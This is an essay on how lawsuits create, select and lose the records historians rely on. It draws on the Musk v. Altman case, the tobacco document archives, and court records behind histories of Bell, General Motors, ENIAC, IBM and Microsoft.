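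Historians can also address questions in Musk's case that a court can leave undecided. A court has to decide who wins and can stop as soon as it finds one sufficient reason, such as a missed deadline. Historians have no deadline for questions about 2017, and they can conclude that Brockman probably hid his preference from Musk while leaving open whether he broke a promise. They also need less proof than a court would, partly because their mistakes would not cost anyone $30 billion.

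Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's headline said "appeals," but its text, like the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, reported only that he intended to. The appeal begins when he files a notice with the court, normally within 30 days of the judgment, so a historian should cite that notice instead of his post on X. His chances looked poor to the judge. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports her saying that the evidence for the jury's finding was substantial and that she was prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot." Appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have realized he had a claim is largely a question of fact. If the Ninth Circuit sent the case back, the witnesses might have to testify again, and each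 side's lawyers would have a transcript of their earlier testimony.

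## The tobacco documents and what happens to records after a case

When the appeals in *Musk v. Altman* are over, the lawyers will probably have to return or destroy most of the files they collected. The tobacco companies' files would normally have been returned or destroyed too. Instead, anyone can search tens of millions of pages of them, including many that no jury saw, so historians can compare the trial exhibits with the rest.

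### How the archive was made

The release of the tobacco documents began in 1994, when someone using the name "Mr. Butts" leaked internal papers from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz gave them to the university library, and the company sued to have them removed. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, a court ruled that the public could see them, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal.

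That leak came to a few thousand pages. In the same year, the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the major tobacco companies, and discovery produced more than 33 million pages. That was too much paper to manage in the usual way, so the judge ordered the companies to put it in two warehouses, known as depositories. Weigum and Ravnitzky (1999), in *Filtered or Unfiltered Information*, report 26 million pages in the Minneapolis depository and 7 million in the one in Guildford, England, which held the files of British American Tobacco (BAT).

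The case settled in May 1998, after a five-month trial, and the companies agreed to keep the depositories open to the public for ten years. They also had to send to Minneapolis any documents they disclosed in other American smoking cases. Only one visitor, a law student, signed in on the first day. The student may well have been Ravnitzky, who was studying law in Minnesota and had used the collection since it opened.

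Later in 1998, 46 state attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the companies. It required the companies to publish their documents on their own websites and pay for an anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative. The foundation gave UCSF $15 million, half of it to build and maintain a document library. The library opened in 2002 with 40 million pages and added the Guildford documents in 2008. The library's copies mattered because the companies' duty to run their websites was due to end in 2010.

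The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999 and won in 2006. (The library's list of lawsuits gives 2006 as the year the suit began.) Judge Gladys Kessler ordered the companies to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits until September 2021. Under a 2011 agreement, which also gave the public a way to challenge redactions, the companies paid UCSF another $6.9 million. By July 2021 the library held 94 million pages, including some from drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel companies.

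### How researchers search it

Nobody can read 94 million pages, so researchers use snowball searching. They start with broad terms, read some of the results, note the names of people, committees and projects, and search for those. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, used this method to find out how Philip Morris's scientists understood addiction around 2000, when the company publicly accepted that nicotine was addictive. Their first searches returned more than 40,000 documents. Limiting the search to Philip Morris's files cut that to about 11,000. Some of those mentioned an internal "Addiction Consensus Group," and searching for that name returned about 700. They based their article on 153 documents.

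They also read documents with neighboring Bates numbers, the serial numbers on a production's pages. Lawyers often copy a folder in order, so the pages on either side of a memo may include a draft or a reply. If the research manager's email about skipping the evals were in an archive like this, a historian might find her boss's answer a few numbers away.

Researchers stop searching when new queries return only documents they have already seen, a point they call saturation. Peeters and Gilmore (2013), in *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe*, reached saturation after narrowing more than 15,000 documents to about 416. Saturation shows that a set of search terms is exhausted, but the company may have used a word nobody tried. Some BAT papers used "zephyr" for cancer, so a search for "cancer" would miss them.

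It is therefore good practice to publish the search terms, as both teams did, so that other people can repeat the search and try different words. Elias and colleagues also discarded documents that repeated information they already had, which makes sense for finding out what views existed inside the company but loses evidence of how common each view was. To estimate that, a historian could read a random sample of everything the company's scientists wrote about addiction. Few researchers seem to do this, but the archive makes it possible, whereas exhibits from an ordinary trial do not.

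Finally, researchers check the documents against outside sources, a practice they call triangulation. Peeters and Gilmore compared BAT's and Philip Morris's old files with 89 recent presentations to investors. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013) could check more thoroughly in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the ... Institute of Medicine Report*. They used about 1,000 company documents to build a timeline of how tobacco companies approached an expert committee on less harmful products, then requested the committee's own files. The 80 documents they received included all the known written exchanges between the committee and the companies, so they could read the correspondence in both sides' files. They still wrote that they could not show that the companies had changed the committee's conclusions.

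### What is missing from it

The companies claimed privilege over about 250,000 documents in the Minnesota case. The court checked a sample, released 39,000 and left 211,000 sealed, including some on marketing to young people. Elias and colleagues excluded files that were still restricted. They called the database "fragmentary" and warned that they might have missed something that would have changed their analysis.

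A subsidiary's files can also be missing from an archive. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* (Muggli, Lee and colleagues, 2008) examines how BAT tried to draw Chinese officials' attention away from secondhand smoke, partly by funding a charity that campaigned against liver disease. Nobody had sued BAT's Chinese subsidiary in the cases that produced the archive, so it held few of the subsidiary's own files. The researchers instead searched the files of people elsewhere in BAT who wrote to the subsidiary. They also had trouble checking their findings against public sources in China, and their records ended in 2002.

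Other records no longer exist. The historian Jon Wiener's 2010 article in The Nation, *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, quotes Kessler's finding that the companies "destroyed documents." Copies sometimes survive elsewhere. In 2009, David Hammond and colleagues identified 60 research documents that Imperial Tobacco in Canada had destroyed in 1992, using copies that its parent company, BAT, still had in England. Some of Musk's vanished messages might also survive on the recipients' phones.

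Peeters and Gilmore found very few documents showing that the large tobacco companies had opposed the 1992 European ban on certain kinds of oral tobacco, and inferred that the companies had not fought it hard. The inference is sound because other researchers had used the same archive to document fierce opposition to later European rules, so a similar campaign against the ban would probably have left traces. The companies also sold almost none of the banned product in Europe at the time.

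Poor indexing hid other documents for years. The companies wrote the public index themselves, under a court order that did not require it to be useful. Weigum and Ravnitzky, who were both active in an anti-smoking group, found many entries with no title or date. They wrote that an entry called "Shoreview City Council" could be a list of members or a plan to avoid rules on underage smoking. Looking for documents about lung cancer took at least fifteen separate searches. The companies' lawyers had a more detailed index. In November 1998 the judge ordered its release, and the companies appealed. The depository also recorded which boxes each visitor had looked at, and the companies could see that record. UCSF's full-text search has since removed much of the difficulty of searching, though it works badly on handwriting and faint copies.

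The collection also shows how little of a production lawyers use. Minnesota's lawyers picked out 1 to 2 percent of it, known as the Select Set, and introduced fewer than 1,000 documents at trial, out of 3.8 million in the Minneapolis depository alone. Lawyers suing in other states mostly reused the Select Set and did little searching of their own, so for a while one legal team's idea of what mattered guided much of the litigation. Reporters who went through the depository found other kinds of stories, such as secret lobbying payments to union leaders and luxurious trips for federal judges to industry-sponsored symposiums.

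### How little research there is on other industries

Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, searched medical databases and found 361 studies based on internal company documents, published between 1982 and April 2011. Of these, 325 (90%) used tobacco documents, 20 used drug companies' documents and nine used manufacturers' documents. The documents came from litigation in 97% of the studies.

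Tobacco companies can hardly account for nine-tenths of what is worth knowing about how companies affect health, even though they have behaved badly. Researchers studied them because there was a searchable library of their documents and money to use it. The US National Cancer Institute spent about $23 million on tobacco document research between 2000 and 2007, while 13 of the 20 articles on drug companies reported no funding or did not mention any.

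Drug companies' documents are also scattered. Three of the articles, the oldest published in 2008, referred readers to websites that had stopped working by May 2013. Another article relied on an expert's three-day examination of files at GlaxoSmithKline's headquarters. His report is public but the files are not, so readers have to trust his choice of what to quote.

The review probably undercounts. Wieland and colleagues' search found only 58% of the journal articles listed in a UCSF bibliography of tobacco research. The review also covered only health research, so it leaves out business historians who have used antitrust exhibits to write about computer companies. Even so, it suggests that if OpenAI's records are easy to search and its competitors' are not, people will write mostly about OpenAI, and readers may take the number of studies as a sign of how badly the company behaved.

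### Historians as paid witnesses

When smokers sued, tobacco companies at first argued that scientists still disagreed about whether cigarettes caused cancer. Later they argued that everybody had always known the risk, so smokers were responsible for their own illness, and their lawyers also hired historians to testify about what the public had known. By 2010, according to The Nation, forty historians had testified for the industry and three against it.

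One of the three, Louis Kyriakoudes, studied the testimony of 18 experts in 27 trials. He found that they had left out the industry's own records, and so gave juries a history in which the tobacco industry "all but ceases to exist." The witnesses said they were studying public awareness and therefore needed only what the public could have seen. Public sources can show what a Florida newspaper printed in 1955, but studying what smokers believed also requires the companies' files, which contain their own surveys of smokers and transcripts of radio and television broadcasts that are hard to find anywhere else. Several witnesses cited a 1954 poll in which about 90% of people had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but those people did not necessarily believe it, particularly when the companies were spending heavily to cast doubt on the claim.

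Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian who also testified for smokers, made a broader criticism in a 2004 essay that History News Network reprinted as *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*. He thought the industry valued his colleagues for what they left out, since they could truthfully say on the stand that they had not researched an awkward subject. He did not accuse them of deliberately misrepresenting history. Kenneth Ludmerer, a historian of medicine, testified that lawyers had drafted one of his expert reports to save him time, and that it reflected his views. In *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006), Proctor pointed out that the industry used historians to show both that the public had always known of the danger and that doctors had honestly doubted it.

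History News Network's *In Defense of Historians as Expert Witnesses*, by a historian who had advised lawyers on both sides, argues that historians in tobacco cases work for outside law firms and not for tobacco companies, that courts want answers to narrow questions and not lectures, and that confidentiality can prevent a consultant from disclosing his role. It also accuses the critics of judging people in the past by present standards. The first point is weak because the companies pay the law firms. The second is a fair description of what courts ask for, but the lawyers choose the question, and a historian can decline one that is too narrow to answer honestly. Richard Abrams of Berkeley refused a job with tobacco lawyers for a similar reason. He had told them he would need to see their clients' records, and they offered to send him a selection.

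Historians on the two sides could earn similar amounts. Ludmerer told The Nation that he had earned perhaps $500,000 from tobacco work, and Proctor said he had averaged about $40,000 a year over twelve years, or about $480,000. The industry's advantage was organization. From 1984 its law firms ran a joint committee that recruited historians and built a shared stock of research, while smokers' lawyers mostly worked alone.

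The quarrel itself came to involve selective quotation, so a reader needs all three of the pieces described here to judge the episode. In 2009, tobacco lawyers accused Proctor of intimidating graduate students who were researching for an opposing historian, and obtained his emails about them. The Nation reported that the emails showed nothing improper. In a letter printed as The Nation's *Re 'Big Tobacco and the Historians'*, the historian J. Matthew Gallman quoted a part of the court record that the article had left out, in which the judge wrote that he could find no "innocent reason" for what Proctor had done. In Grossman and Wiener's *More debate over Jon Wiener's tobacco expose*, Wiener replied that the same judge had refused to bar Proctor from testifying, and had noted in his order that he had never met Proctor or held an evidentiary hearing.

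Historians who testify for plaintiffs face similar questions. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who study industrial disease, have testified against makers of lead paint and other products, and their book *Deceit and Denial* (2002) drew partly on records that plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained. Chemical companies facing a lawsuit hired another historian to attack the book and, in 2004, subpoenaed the scholars who had reviewed it for the publisher. Rosner and Markowitz have also helped build ToxicDocs, a free online collection of company records on hazards such as lead and asbestos. Critics can search it for documents that the two historians missed or chose not to use, which is probably the best answer a paid witness can give to the charge of selecting evidence.

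Historians of computing may receive similar offers as AI lawsuits multiply. An expert can usually see confidential files that other historians cannot, but must agree in writing to obey the protective order and so cannot publish what is in them.

### What usually happens to the records

Few court records end up in a library. Under the federal rules, parties file most discovery material only if they use it in the case, so the court never has the full production. The Northern District of California, where Musk sued, publishes a model protective order that many parties adopt. It gives each side 60 days after the case and any appeals end to return or destroy the other side's protected material and certify in writing that it has. Lawyers may keep a set of the filings, transcripts and exhibits but must not disclose the confidential parts. If *Musk v. Altman* follows the model, Musk's lawyers will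 have to return or destroy any part of OpenAI's production that is still protected. A historian who hopes to see it would have to act before that deadline and would have no obvious legal right to it.

The exhibits are safer, but they can still be lost. After a case ends, court clerks commonly return trial exhibits to the lawyers who offered them, and may throw away any that nobody collects. The copies that the lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* published each day may not be online in ten years.

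The docket, the court's numbered list of filings, remains. The public can read federal dockets through a government website called PACER, which charges ten cents a page, up to $3 for most documents, so reading everything in a long case is expensive. A nonprofit, Free Law Project, posts free copies of documents that its users have already bought, so famous filings are easy to find but dull ones often aren't. PACER users can't search the text of filings, and a docket entry may be labeled only "Exhibit 43." State courts have their own systems, so PACER doesn't cover Musk's first lawsuit or the Raine family's case over their son's death.

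### The Juul and opioid settlements

Documents usually become public after a case because one side bargained for their release. North Carolina sued Juul, the e-cigarette company, for marketing to teenagers, and in June 2021 Juul agreed to pay $40 million and to let documents from the case become public. In February 2021 the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to pay nearly $600 million to most US states over its advice to opioid manufacturers, and to release tens of thousands of internal documents. The Massachusetts version of that agreement let McKinsey black out trade secrets, but the firm has to review those redactions after seven years and release the pages that no longer qualify. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened an online archive of opioid documents in March 2021. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, promised in its 2021 bankruptcy plan to release more than 30 million documents,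 including some communications with its lawyers. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in 2024 because of the protection it gave the company's owners, so the release had to wait for a new plan.

Disclosed files are of little use if nobody can search them. That lesson from the Minneapolis depository informs the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Technical Recommendations for Preserving Industry Documents Disclosed in Litigation* (2021). The library wants companies to supply each document in its original format as well as in standard copies, with details such as its author, date, attachments and the person whose files it came from. It would allow redactions for privilege, trade secrets and personal information, but not for executive pay. Trade secret claims would lapse after three years unless an independent reviewer renewed them. Companies would have to publish a list of their redactions, and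 the settlement would pay for processing and storage. Digital files need constant maintenance, and a $5 million endowment has kept the tobacco collection online.

Most of these disclosure terms came from government lawsuits. A state attorney general can tell voters that disclosure is a public benefit, and may accept a smaller payment to get it. A private plaintiff usually wants money or an injunction, and a defendant will often pay extra for secrecy, as the secret settlement between Apple and Musk's companies suggests. *Musk v. Altman* is even less likely to lead to disclosure terms. OpenAI won at trial, so unless an appeal revives the case, it has no reason to release its files as part of a settlement. If the documents an AI company produces in litigation ever go into a public library, it will most likely be through a settlement with a state, perhaps over harm to children.

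### What exists for the AI labs

Nobody has built a library of AI company documents on the scale of the tobacco archive. Three kinds of source partly substitute for one, each made for another purpose.

The companies' own websites are the easiest source to use, but OpenAI can edit or remove its posts on the Musk dispute at any time, and the extracts in them have no Bates numbers to show what came before and after. Historians who rely on a post should save a dated copy.

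News outlets and newsletters publish lists of the best exhibits, such as Heath's selection from the January 2026 unsealing. These lists are useful for finding documents, but their compilers choose what will interest readers from what lawyers had already chosen to win a case. An email about an ordinary budget meeting is unlikely to be picked both times, even though several hundred such emails might show what a lab spent its time on better than the records of any quarrel.

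A volunteer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, compiled the founders' emails in date order from Musk's court filings and OpenAI's blog. The collection is the most convenient way to read them, but the compiler warned that he had used AI to help prepare the text and that readers should check the originals before quoting. It also matters which source each email came from, because OpenAI chose the ones on its blog. The core of the collection dates from late 2024, more than a year before the thousands of pages that came out in January 2026. Internal Tech Emails publishes individual messages from court cases and often gives the source of each one.

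All three tend to lose the details that UCSF asks companies to supply. A retyped email won't show whose files it came from, and may no longer show who else received a copy or what was attached. For Brockman's notes, the most useful details would be the dates he created and last changed each file. The extracts are dated November 6, 2017, and read as if he wrote them that day, but only the original files could help show whether he revised any of them later. Musk's lawyers may have that information. If it is confidential and they never filed it, they may have to delete it within two months of the case's end.

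## Company histories written from court records

Few business historians have had anything like the tobacco archive. Much of the best-known writing about telephone, car and computer companies relies on whatever material came out in a single lawsuit, and some of the writers had worked for one of the parties. Many of the questions they tried to answer also came from those lawsuits.

### Bell's lawyers and the telephone

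In *Who Invented the Telephone?* (2010), the historian Christopher Beauchamp traces much of Alexander Graham Bell's fame as the inventor of the telephone to the work of his company's lawyers.

Bell received his patent in March 1876. Earlier devices sent sound by switching a current on and off, which could carry pitch but not speech. Bell realized that speech needed a continuous current that varied with the sound. In January 1879, just before his company's first infringement trial, he wanted to rely on the parts of the patent that covered this varying current. His lawyer, Chauncey Smith, insisted on the fifth claim, which covered using this current for "transmitting vocal or other sounds." Bell wrote of a "regular pitched battle" between them and worried himself ill, but Smith got his way. Bell was delighted to find that the other side had prepared for his argument but not Smith's.

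Western Union, the telegraph company behind the defense, settled later that year and left the telephone business. It gave up the claims of its own inventors, including Elisha Gray, who had filed a notice describing a telephone on the same day as Bell's application. The settlement therefore removed one of the strongest rival claims before any judge had weighed the evidence for it.

Judge John Lowell held in 1881, in a suit against a smaller company, that Bell had "discovered a new art." Under this reading, Bell's rights covered any electrical transmission of speech, even with better equipment made by others. Bell's company later filed about 600 suits. In Britain, a leading electrical journal called the broad reading preposterous, and the Royal Society later honored Bell for "his share in the invention."

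American patents went to the first true inventor, even if someone else had filed first, so anyone who wanted to break Bell's telephone monopoly needed an earlier inventor. One group of businessmen formed a company around Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, and his lawyers collected 8,000 pages of testimony. Another claimant said he had heard frogs croaking over his apparatus in Wisconsin in 1851. Bell's company hired Pinkerton detectives to find discrediting details. In 1888 the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent by four votes to three, and the dissenters thought Drawbaugh had come first. The case left historians thousands of pages about a village mechanic's work that nobody would otherwise have written down, although lawyers found the witnesses.

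The Supreme Court hearing also shows how an exhibit can mislead when it loses its context. Drawbaugh's lawyer, Lysander Hill, produced what he took to be Bell's original application, covered in penciled changes. He argued that Bell's side had smuggled a clean forgery into the Patent Office to hide what Bell had stolen from Gray. Bell's lawyer, James Storrow, replied that the paper was a copy of a specification for an English patent, that the pencil notes were his own, and that someone had left it among the records of the Western Union case by mistake. Even Bell's opponents in the courtroom thought Storrow had completely refuted the accusation.

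Beauchamp still considers Bell the strongest candidate to have transmitted speech first, though he finds the evidence that Bell took something from Gray "circumstantial but suggestive." His main argument is that the courts, by giving Bell such broad rights, treated the telephone as one man's invention, when it could also be described as a series of improvements by several people. Few people have questioned the courts' view since. Bell's company, later AT&T, kept him in its publicity for decades. When the Patent Office put him first on its 1936 list of great American inventors, AT&T and its subsidiaries formed the largest business in the world.

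Beauchamp could see past the legal story because he had sources beyond the court record. Bell's letters to his wife reveal the quarrel with Smith, and a notebook that one of the dissenting justices kept during the hearings shows how closely he studied Drawbaugh's evidence. In a review of Beauchamp's later book, excerpted in Reason's *Patent Lawyers, Crony Capitalism, and the Invention of the Telephone*, Graeme Gooday described the lawyers' reading of the patent as "often at odds with Bell's own." Attempts to correct that reading can go too far. According to the summary line of Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires* (2026), the patent "never described a speaking telephone," but its fifth claim mentions vocal sounds.

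### General Motors and the du Pont exhibits

The chemical company du Pont bought a large stake in General Motors around the end of the First World War. In 1949 the Justice Department sued, arguing that du Pont had used its shares to control GM and win its orders for paint and fabrics. The 1954 trial ruling, *United States v. EI Du Pont De Nemours and Company*, lists control of management and policies first among the objectives the government attributed to the defendants. To prove this control, the government's lawyers put letters, committee papers and reorganization plans from GM's early years into evidence. The trial judge ruled for du Pont, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1957, as EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Orders Du Pont to Disburse GM Holdings* recounts. The Court held that the government did not need to show that anyone had intended a monopoly.

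Alfred Chandler, the leading American business historian of his generation, cited these exhibits repeatedly in his notes to the GM chapter of *Strategy and Structure* (1962). The chapter describes how Alfred Sloan and Pierre du Pont reorganized GM after it nearly collapsed in 1920. Each car division ran its own business, while a head office controlled the money and the long-term plans. Chandler argued that big companies adopted this structure because it was efficient. His account became the standard one, and American Heritage told readers they could not do better than Chandler for understanding GM's recovery.

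The lawsuit's records were useful for Chandler's subject because the government had to show who gave orders at the top of GM. The government's exhibits included many documents on committees and reporting lines, as well as letters between senior executives. It had no reason to collect much about assembly-line workers or car dealers, so a historian writing about them would have needed other sources.

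Antitrust law also nearly kept another major source, Sloan's *My Years with General Motors*, out of print. The memoir was due to appear in October 1959 with GM's permission, but the company's lawyers held it up. John McDonald, Sloan's ghostwriter, sued, and the book came out in 1964 and became a best-seller. McDonald told the story in *A Ghost's Memoir*. Chandler had helped with the research for the memoir, so his book and Sloan's are less independent than they look. When they agree about the 1920s, both may be relying on the same papers.

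Chandler could have drawn a different conclusion from the exhibits. Freeland, in *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*, also worked from primary records and found that GM had deliberately departed from the efficient model for most of its history. In his view, senior executives did so because they needed the cooperation of the division managers, whom the model was supposed to keep out of policymaking.

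### ENIAC and the quarrel over Atanasoff

ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, was running by the end of 1945. Its main designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, applied for a patent in 1947 and sold their company in 1950. By the time the Patent Office granted the patent in 1964, many companies were making computers. Sperry Rand, the new owner, demanded royalties from every competitor except IBM, and in 1967 Honeywell sued to have the patent declared invalid.

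Like Bell's opponents, Honeywell's lawyers needed an earlier inventor. They built much of their case around John Atanasoff of Iowa State College, who had made a small electronic computer with his assistant Clifford Berry and shown it to Mauchly in 1941. Iowa State University's *Patent/Court Case* reports that in 1968 lawyers for Honeywell and another company subpoenaed records from Sperry Rand, IBM and the university, as well as Eckert's and Mauchly's personal papers. Atanasoff was excited by the idea of building a working machine for the courtroom from the plans Mauchly had seen.

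On October 19, 1973, Judge Earl Larson ruled the patent invalid. He found that Eckert and Mauchly "did not themselves first invent the automatic electronic digital computer" but had derived it from Atanasoff. He also held that a paper John von Neumann circulated in 1945 had made the design public too long before the patent application. Sperry Rand did not appeal. Ames Lab's *The Trial* gives the correct date for the ruling, but the archivist J. M. Duffin (1999) and the Hagley Museum and Library give October 10.

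People have argued about the finding ever since. A letter in Invention & Technology's *What of Atanasoff?* (1991) criticized the magazine for an article on early computers that did not mention the finding. Duffin's guide to the trial records, written for the University of Pennsylvania, reports nearly universal agreement that Eckert and Mauchly were the two people most responsible for ENIAC's success. Eckert and Mauchly could have built ENIAC and also taken a basic idea from Atanasoff, so both positions can be right. Larson had to decide whether the patent claimed something new that was the applicants' own work. Historians can also ask which machine worked and which one later engineers copied. ENIAC has the stronger case on those questions, since Atanasoff's machine was never fully operational.

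Books on both sides of the dispute drew on the trial records. Nancy Stern's *From ENIAC to UNIVAC* (1981) is a history of Eckert and Mauchly's machines. Alice and Arthur Burks used the testimony to argue for Atanasoff in *The First Electronic Computer* (1988), although Arthur Burks had worked on ENIAC. Without the lawsuit, few people would have had a reason to search for Atanasoff's papers or question Mauchly about his trip to Iowa.

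How the lawyers arranged the records can also influence a reader. Honeywell submitted more than 27,000 exhibits, mostly in date order, starting with an 1864 memoir by Charles Babbage, a designer of mechanical computers. It wanted to show that inventions are the work of many people over time, and anyone who goes through the boxes in order follows that argument without opening a brief. Sperry Rand grouped its 7,167 exhibits by subject, and it is often hard to tell why certain documents are together without its lawyers' guide.

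No single institution had a complete set of the ENIAC trial records. Sperry Rand gave copies to the University of Pennsylvania in 1974 for the professor who had supervised ENIAC, but the university did not tell researchers it had them until 1989. Sperry Rand's other set, at Hagley, stayed closed until 1998. Honeywell gave its records to the Charles Babbage Institute in Minnesota in 1984. The three institutions combined their holdings on microfilm with a federal grant, which NHPRC's *ENIAC Project Gets Attention* (1996) announced. The transcript became available as a PDF only in 2017, and Computer History Museum's *ENIAC trial transcript, plaintiff's brief, and related documents* notes that some pages are illegible.

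Honeywell's series still had 4,250 numbers with no exhibit, and archivists could identify only 940 of the missing items. Many of those concerned IBM, and someone may have removed them after the trial. The lawyers may also have reserved some numbers and never used them. In AI cases, unused reserved numbers would inflate any page count estimated from the serial numbers.

### Two histories of IBM

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolizing the computer market and dropped the case in January 1982. No judge ruled on whether IBM had broken the law, and economists who had worked on the case continued the argument in books.

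Franklin Fisher of MIT had been one of IBM's main expert witnesses. Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood (1985), in *Folded, Spindled and Mutilated*, blamed the failure of the government's case against IBM on analytical errors by the government and its economists. Their publisher describes them as "participants for the defense." Fisher also wrote a companion volume with James McKie and Richard Mancke, *IBM and the U.S. Data Processing Industry: An Economic History* (1983). This standard history of the industry grew out of testimony the three had prepared for IBM's side of the trial, which a student would not learn from a library catalog.

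Richard DeLamarter, a government economist on the case, took the opposite view in *Big Blue* (1986). The Shape of Code's *Two approaches to arguing the 1969 IBM antitrust case* (2017) compares how DeLamarter and Fisher's group measured IBM's market share. DeLamarter took figures from internal memos, because IBM's top managers watched their share obsessively. Fisher's group argued that the relevant market was the whole American data processing industry, which made IBM's share smaller.

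The blog clearly sides with DeLamarter, but the memos do not settle the point. They are excellent evidence of which competitors IBM's managers worried about, though weaker evidence of whether customers could have bought something else, which a court needs to know to define a market. Fisher also argued that in a fast-changing industry high profits may be only a temporary reward for being ahead. A historian who copies a market share from either book also adopts one side's answer to the main legal question in the case.

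DeLamarter's documents also include advice from IBM's lawyers, who told managers to avoid "containment of competitive threats" and write "maintain position of leadership" instead. Google gave its staff similar lessons decades later. If IBM memos written after this advice mention leadership but not threats, the lawyers may have changed the managers' vocabulary without changing their plans.

Some of IBM's documents came out while the government's case was still in progress. Gerald Brock had access to internal IBM documents for *The U.S. Computer Industry*, which appeared in 1975, the year the case went to trial. A law journal's *Book Review* credited that access for a "fascinating insight" into how a dominant company set prices and planned products.

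The lawsuit may also have changed the events that these books describe. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would start charging for software and services separately from its machines, which helped independent software companies grow. IBM had other reasons for the change, and historians still disagree about how much the lawsuit mattered.

### Microsoft's emails and the internet

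Microsoft dominated software in the 1990s, but it came late to the internet and went on to play a small part in search and social networking. The usual explanation is that successful companies grow complacent. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) could test that explanation in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* because the government's 1998 antitrust suit had made many internal emails and memos public.

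They found that Microsoft's managers noticed the internet early. Staff formally proposed a browser to senior management in April 1994. Management decided to build only the software that connected a PC to the internet, because Bill Gates doubted that anyone would make much money from programs that ran on open standards. A few employees kept working on the idea without permission, and in April 1995 they arranged an evening of web surfing for Gates, who spent much of the night online. The next month he sent a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave," which became government exhibit 20. Exhibit 21 was a memo titled "The Web is the Next Platform" by Ben Slivka, who led the browser team.

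Bresnahan and colleagues argue that Microsoft's difficulty was a conflict between two of its own businesses. The browser group wanted its product on every computer, including old ones and Macs. The Windows group wanted people to buy Windows 95, so it did not want attractive new software to run on older versions of Windows. Both groups depended on Microsoft's reputation with outside developers and its control over what PC makers installed, but they needed to use these in different ways. After Microsoft beat Netscape, whose browser had been the market leader, management gave the Windows group control of Microsoft's browser.

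This account is more convincing than a story about complacency, because dated memos show what managers knew and when. But the government chose the evidence to prove a very similar claim, that Microsoft saw the browser as a threat to Windows and used its power over PC makers to stop Netscape, so the exhibits are full of arguments about browsers and Windows. If something else, such as a shortage of good engineers, held Microsoft's managers back just as much, the exhibits might contain much less about it.

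The academics who wrote these histories also worked on antitrust cases. *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries* identifies Bresnahan as the chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division when the court was deciding what to do about Microsoft. Fisher, who had defended IBM, testified for the government against Microsoft. These roles do not discredit either man's work, but neither was an outside observer. Bresnahan and his co-authors reduced their dependence on the exhibits by corresponding with Slivka in 2008 and using other published histories.

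Their article also covers IBM's personal computer business, for which they had no comparable set of trial emails. IBM had let its PC division run almost independently and then brought it back under control by 1985. They report that few written records of that decision exist, and they cannot say whether senior managers had calculated that it would pay or had lost patience with an internal fight. For Microsoft, they can date Gates's change of mind to within a few weeks.

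### When lawyers want the historian's notes

Historians who interview people can also be drawn into a lawsuit. In 1997 Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard interviewed more than 40 current and former Netscape employees for *Competing on Internet Time* (1998). Microsoft obtained the manuscript before publication and found quotations suggesting that Netscape's own mistakes had damaged it, a central argument in Microsoft's defense. It subpoenaed the professors' notes, recordings and transcripts.

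The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to make the professors give Microsoft their notes. The court held in *In Re* (1998) that scholars preparing work for publication deserve the same kind of protection as journalists, because otherwise people would stop talking to them. A judge must still weigh the need for the material against the harm of disclosing it. Microsoft had a real use for the notes, but the manuscript named the people it quoted, so Microsoft's lawyers could have questioned them directly. The professors were not parties to the case and had promised the interviewees a chance to check their quotations.

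Confidentiality had been fairly loose. A Netscape official sat in on the interviews, and Netscape's managers saw the planned quotations before the people quoted did. The court still thought the promise of confidentiality deserved protection. It also approved the trial judge's offer to look at particular notes privately if a quotation conflicted with other evidence. The offer was sensible, because one Netscape executive had testified that he could not remember making a remark the book attributed to him.

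The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warns that courts in the First Circuit do not always protect researchers' material. In 2012 and 2013, the circuit's appeals court required Boston College to surrender some of its recorded interviews with former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups. The British authorities wanted the interviews for a murder investigation.

Anyone now interviewing former OpenAI or xAI employees could face a subpoena from either company. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has protected even material that was not confidential, but a strong enough need can override that protection, so interviewers should not promise absolute secrecy. They should decide before the first interview which recordings to keep, because destroying recordings after a subpoena arrives could be illegal.

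### Which lessons fit the AI labs

Historians are already starting to ask the questions that lawsuits raised. Bell's opponents had to ask who invented the telephone first, the government had to ask who controlled GM, and Musk had to ask whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed a charity. Brockman's notes mention "policy gradients" in passing. That mention might interest a historian of the technology more than anything around it, but no lawyer needed to ask him about it.

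AI has no close equivalent yet to the court disputes over Bell and Atanasoff. In those cases, patents depended on who invented something first, and investors paid to find out. AI researchers published many of their main methods in papers with names and dates, and the lawsuits so far have mostly concerned money, books, markets and injuries. Disputes over credit for ideas exist in AI, but they have mostly stayed out of court.

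OpenAI's victory is also unlikely to establish its version of events the way Bell's victory established his. Judges accepted Bell's account of the invention, and his company then dominated the industry for about a century. OpenAI won because the claims were filed too late, so no court adopted its account of 2017. Drawbaugh's backers had little reason to keep promoting him after they lost, but Musk owns a competing lab and a social network where he can keep repeating his version. OpenAI has a large audience too, and the account most people learn may depend more on publicity than on the verdict.

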